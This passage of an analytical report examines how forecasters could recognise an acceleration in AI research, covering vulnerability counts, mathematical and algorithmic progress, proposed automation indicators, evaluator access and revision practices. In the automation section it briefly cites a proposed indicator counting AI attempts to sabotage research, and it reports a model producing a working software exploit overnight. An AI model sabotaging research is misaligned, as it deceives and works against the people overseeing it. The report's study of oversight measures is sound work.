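| Microsoft | 1,243 | 1,927 (to 11 August) | 2.5-fold | 1% |

The US national database had also recorded as many vulnerabilities by early August as in all of 2025. Severe vulnerabilities generally increased less than minor ones. The number of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited rose by 10% in the first half of 2026, compared with 45% for all vulnerabilities in the same company's statistics. However, attackers can start exploiting a vulnerability months or years after its disclosure.

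METR found that progress in mathematics has probably accelerated, though the change is hard to measure. Researchers submitted 743 combinatorics papers to the main preprint server in July 2026, compared with 377 in January, but not every paper contains a discovery. Counting solutions to listed open problems is a better way to measure important progress, but mathematicians solve few of these problems. They solved 13 of the 100 problems on Ben Green's list from 2019 to 2025, then two more and half of a third in about eight months, some with AI. If the half counts as a whole, there was about a one in eight chance of solving three or more in that time at the old rate.

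Other lists are even less informative. Only five of the eighteen problems Stephen Smale listed in 1998 had been solved, one of them with AI. A list of 78 problems in computational geometry showed no acceleration. Mathematicians had solved one Millennium Prize problem in the 26 years to August 2026, and OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution less than a month later. The much longer list of Paul Erdős's problems shows faster progress in 2024 and again in 2026. But Cunningham and Rush had to infer many of the solution dates from the years of cited papers, and they cannot explain the rise in 2024.

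There was no clear acceleration in algorithms across seven long-running efforts, which included the chess engine Stockfish, file compression, matrix multiplication and two contests to train small AI models faster. Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, with no sign of a faster pace. In the nanoGPT training contest, progress became regular in September 2025 after eight months with little improvement. Participants credited AI with only five contributions, but other participants may have used it without saying so.

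Cunningham and Rush found this surprising, since researchers had reported in January that a simple AI system could cheaply improve on the best results for five optimisation problems. They suggest four reasons why AI might have accelerated some fields more than others:

- People may have spent far more on AI in some fields. Anthropic alone offered up to $100 million in Mythos Preview credits for finding and fixing vulnerabilities.
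- AI may be better at some kinds of discovery, because of the problems themselves or because developers trained it more on them.
- Companies may keep some discoveries secret, especially those that help them build AI.
- In fields with poor records, an acceleration would be harder to see.

The study also quotes developers who say their models made discoveries without expert guidance. Anthropic, for example, says engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview to find a vulnerability overnight and had a working exploit by morning. But experts may still have contributed by training the model, choosing the problem or checking the result.

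Of these measures, progress in algorithms is the closest to AI research, but it would have misled a forecaster. METR later estimated that Anthropic's progress had been faster for ten months at a time when the public record still showed no speedup. Anthropic also limits how much its public model Fable 5 will help with frontier AI development, which may have widened the gap between public and private research. Vulnerability reports could falsely suggest faster progress, because more spending on finding vulnerabilities can by itself increase the number of reports.

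### Proposed measures of automation

Laboratories could publish better indicators than these. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen. Some mainly concern how well people supervise AI, such as the number of times an AI system has tried to sabotage research, so the table lists only those that seem most useful for recognising a change of pace.

| Measure | Sign that AI is speeding up research | How it could mislead |
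|---|---|---|
| Scores on AI research tasks | Models complete more of the work alone | Tests saturate and leave out long, vaguely defined projects |
| Computing power needed for a fixed score | It falls faster each year | Larger training runs can produce some of the same gain |
| Researchers' use of time | They spend more of it directing and checking AI | Company priorities may have changed |
| AI's role in major decisions | Staff adopt its advice on training runs | Staff may understate its role, or the advice may be poor |
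| Research headcount | Fewer people do the same work | Headcount can stay high or rise until automation is almost complete |
| Division of computing power | More goes to running AI inside the company | Staff may run agents wastefully |
| Computing's share of research spending | It rises relative to salaries | Chip prices and wages also affect it |
| Actions AI may take without approval | The list grows | A company may simply have become less careful |

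How laboratories use time, computing power and permissions could change within weeks of a useful new model. The computing power needed to reach a fixed score would fall later, because the improved methods have to exist first, but it is the only one of these measures that directly tracks AI progress. Headcount could change last, because AI makes people's work more valuable as long as some steps still need them. A forecaster who waits for laboratories to shrink their research teams could therefore miss most of an acceleration.

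Chan and colleagues expect companies to consider some of these figures too sensitive to publish. They recommend that governments collect them confidentially and perhaps release industry-wide totals. Such totals would hide an acceleration at a single company, like the one at OpenAI in 2024 and apparently the one at Anthropic in 2025. Outsiders can already estimate headcount and the division of computing power from public sources. None of the fourteen measures has a long enough record to show whether it changes before capability scores do.

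### What outside access adds

Evaluators with access to a laboratory can compare these indicators with the scores of unreleased models. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also gave METR records of who had contributed to progress, surveys by team, data on code output and spending on AI agents, and forecasts for a future model. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

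The scores of unreleased models were especially valuable because Mythos Preview's score alone could not show whether progress had jumped once or was now on a faster trend. In the earlier worked example of a doubled rate, telling these apart took four models. METR had four once it could see the scores of the three internal models that followed Mythos.

Anthropic redacted some of the evidence, including METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR could still say how much access it had received, that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether a finding depended on the redacted material, so readers know which conclusions they have to take on trust. According to Infobae, METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. KSL reports that redactions also prevented METR from giving more detailed estimates in its separate review of Anthropic's August risk report.

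Access on these terms depends on the company's consent. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but they give it free use of their models, and a company whose figures looked bad could decline the next study. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the full report. Less drastically, a company and an evaluator could agree on a few yes-or-no questions before the evaluator sees any data, such as whether the best internal model is more than a certain distance above the old trend. The company could let the evaluator publish the answers without revealing how it improved its models.

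Access also has to be continuous to shorten the recognition lag by much. METR worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks before it published anything. Sam McCandlish says in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat that Anthropic has separately committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company. These evaluators could report on each new model as it is finished, if Anthropic lets them publish that quickly.

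### Deciding in advance what would count as a change

A forecaster who decides how to interpret a result only after seeing it can nearly always find a reason to wait. Writing down beforehand what result would settle the question makes this harder. In April 2026, for example, Mythos Preview was about 6 AECI points above Anthropic's old trend line, and the break from that trend was estimated to have happened in October 2025. The best model in October 2026 should still be about 6 points above the line if the break was a one-off jump, but about 12 points above it if the rate had risen to 1.9 times its old value. In April, a forecaster could have decided to accept a lasting change in the rate if the best model that October was more than 9 points above the line.

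If scores scatter by 2 points and the forecaster knows the size of the possible jump, chance will put a model on the wrong side of that threshold about one time in 15. A test in July would have given an answer three months earlier, but the two predictions would have been only about 3 points apart, at roughly 6 and 9 points. With a threshold halfway between them, the test would give the wrong answer more than one time in five.

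The forecaster would also have had to specify the type of model. If the forecaster had counted the next release of any size, they would have rejected the acceleration because of Claude Opus 4.7, a smaller model.

Todd chose Anthropic's revenue growth in advance as an indicator that did not depend on benchmarks. Revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, partly because Anthropic was taking market share from OpenAI. That source of growth would run out once Anthropic earned most of the industry's revenue. Todd therefore planned to watch over the following three to six months whether Anthropic's growth stayed close to its old rate or slowed to OpenAI's. Growth close to the old rate would suggest that AI as a whole was accelerating. This is a good test because industry-wide acceleration and market share gains would lead to different growth rates, although prices and marketing also affect revenue.

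A criterion has to be measurable as well as clear. The Redwood Research author who promised to revise if Anthropic's staff really were four times as productive defined this as the company valuing its AI as much as having all its technical staff work at four times their normal speed without AI. That definition is precise, but nobody can run the comparison, so the author would still have had to judge whether Anthropic had reached the threshold.

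Choosing the test beforehand also reduces false alarms. It is less certain to make forecasters revise sooner, because someone who sets too high a threshold can use it as an excuse to wait.

### Fixed revision dates

A forecaster who revises only after striking news may overlook a change that shows up as several small surprises. Scheduled reviews force them to look at the accumulated evidence, but the interval between reviews limits how quickly they can respond. Anthropic publishes its risk reports every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The August edition covered events only up to 15 July, as Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*. If the next report follows the same pattern, readers will learn about a change that happened on 16 July four to seven months after it occurred.

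Outside review adds delay. METR published its review of the August report on 5 November, twelve weeks after the report came out, according to METR's *Updates*.

Frequent surveys do not guarantee that forecasters will use new evidence. LEAP surveys its panel every month, yet the panel's median time-horizon forecasts in spring 2026 still matched METR's old growth rate. Survey organisers could show participants the growth rate over the past year beside the long-run rate and ask them to explain which they are using. Forecasters can also revise their forecasts every quarter, and sooner if a result meets a criterion they set in advance.

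### Scoring past forecasts

Scoring old forecasts can reveal a consistent bias, such as predicting too low a score for nearly every new model. It is much less useful for checking how well someone estimates the probability of a change in trend, because such changes are so rare. Suppose one forecaster gives a change a 2% chance in every two-month period for seven years, and another gives it 5%. Two changes in those 42 periods would be only 1.8 times as likely under the second forecaster's estimate as under the first's.

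The urn experiments also suggest caution, because feedback clearly helped only when the signals were most precise. Forecasters will learn more from scoring many short-range predictions, such as the next model's results on several indices, than from waiting years to score a date for AGI. But even on short-range predictions, forecasters who always extend the old trend will score well during a long period of steady progress, so a good score from before the trend breaks is a poor reason to trust a forecaster afterwards.

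### Whether to revise in small steps

The most accurate forecasters in a four-year geopolitical tournament made frequent, small updates, while less skilled ones tended to confirm their first judgement or make rare, large revisions. *Small Steps to Accuracy* (Atanasov et al., 2020) bases this finding on more than 400,000 forecasts on almost 500 questions.

People who made small updates were more accurate because their initial forecasts were better and left them less to correct, so limiting the size of each revision would not necessarily make a forecaster more accurate. Frequent updaters also looked at more information. The questions were different too, since most concerned whether an event would happen by a deadline, and evidence on such questions often builds up gradually.

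Limiting the size of revisions would seriously delay recognition of an abrupt change. In the earlier example of an index whose rate doubles, a forecaster with a hazard rate of 5% should raise the probability of a change from 9% after one model to 61% after two. A forecaster who never revises by more than 10 percentage points at a time would be at 19% after the second model and would pass 50% only after the sixth, a year after the change.

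Small revisions to a forecast are appropriate when the evidence arrives in small pieces. A forecaster who also follows code output, pretraining loss and staff surveys between releases may make several modest revisions, while someone who looks only at record scores has to make a single large one. The forecaster should still make a large revision when a single result justifies it. Several revisions in the same direction are a sign that they have been too small.

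### Assigning someone to argue for a break

A forecasting group can ask one member to make the best case that the trend has changed, even if nobody believes it. In April 2026, that person could have pointed out that Mythos Preview's score was exactly what progress at 1.9 times the old rate would have produced. The role might help most when everyone shares the same reasons for doubt, or when members defer to one another's estimates, as the best-known AI forecasters did that summer.

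Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that people who sincerely disagreed stimulated more original thinking in a group than people playing devil's advocate. A group would therefore probably do better to include someone who expects an acceleration than to assign someone to argue for one. Either way, a person whose job is to find breaks in the trend will find some that are not there. Asking a second member to argue that the trend is unchanged would reduce that risk, provided both put probabilities on their conclusions.

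### Which practices have the best evidence

The table ranks the indicators and rules by how well the evidence supports using them to recognise changes in pace earlier. For the last five, the benefit is only plausible.

| Practice | Evidence | Main source of false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Outside access to unreleased models | In one case it provided scores that could separate a jump from a faster trend | One company's catch-up |
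| Frequent updating | A large tournament links it to accuracy, but on other kinds of question | Reacting to noise |
| Code output, corrected for length and computing power | One estimate came close, four months early | Code of little value |
| Repeated staff surveys | A corrected estimate was useful in March but far too high in October | Enthusiasm for a new model |
| Controlled trials | They exposed overestimates in 2025, but selection has since made them unreliable | Few, since selection hides gains |
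| Scoring past forecasts | Feedback helps in some experiments, but little when signals are noisy | Trusting someone who was lucky |
| Public rates of discovery | Algorithms showed no change ten months after Anthropic's estimated break | More spending on the search |
| Criteria set in advance | Plausible, with good statistical reasons | A threshold set too low |
| Most proposed measures of automation | Plausible, but without a track record | More use of AI without faster progress |
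| Fixed revision dates | Plausible, though monthly surveys alone did not produce timely forecasts | Few, if revisions are infrequent |
| A limit on the size of revisions | Plausible only when evidence arrives gradually | Few, but long delays after abrupt change |
| An assigned advocate for a break | Plausible, though sincere disagreement probably works better | The advocate's incentive to find a break |

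Outside access ranks first, although only one case supports it, because it supplied evidence about the change that forecasters were trying to recognise. The tournament provides far more data on frequent updating, but its participants were not watching for a change in a growth rate. Criteria set in advance rank low only because few forecasters have tried them. Recording them takes almost no effort, and if forecasters start now, they will be able to see at the next change of pace whether the criteria work.
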